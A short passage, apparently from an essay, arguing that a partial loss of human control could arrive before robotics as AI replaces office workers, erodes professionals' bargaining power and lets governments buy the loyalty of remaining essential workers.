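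A partial loss of control could come sooner because it doesn't require robots. AI might replace most office workers while electricians, miners and nurses kept their jobs. Accountants and lawyers would lose much of their bargaining power, and a government could keep the remaining essential workers loyal with high pay, as oil states do with their armies. Those workers could still halt the economy by striking, but they might have little reason to strike on anyone else's behalf.
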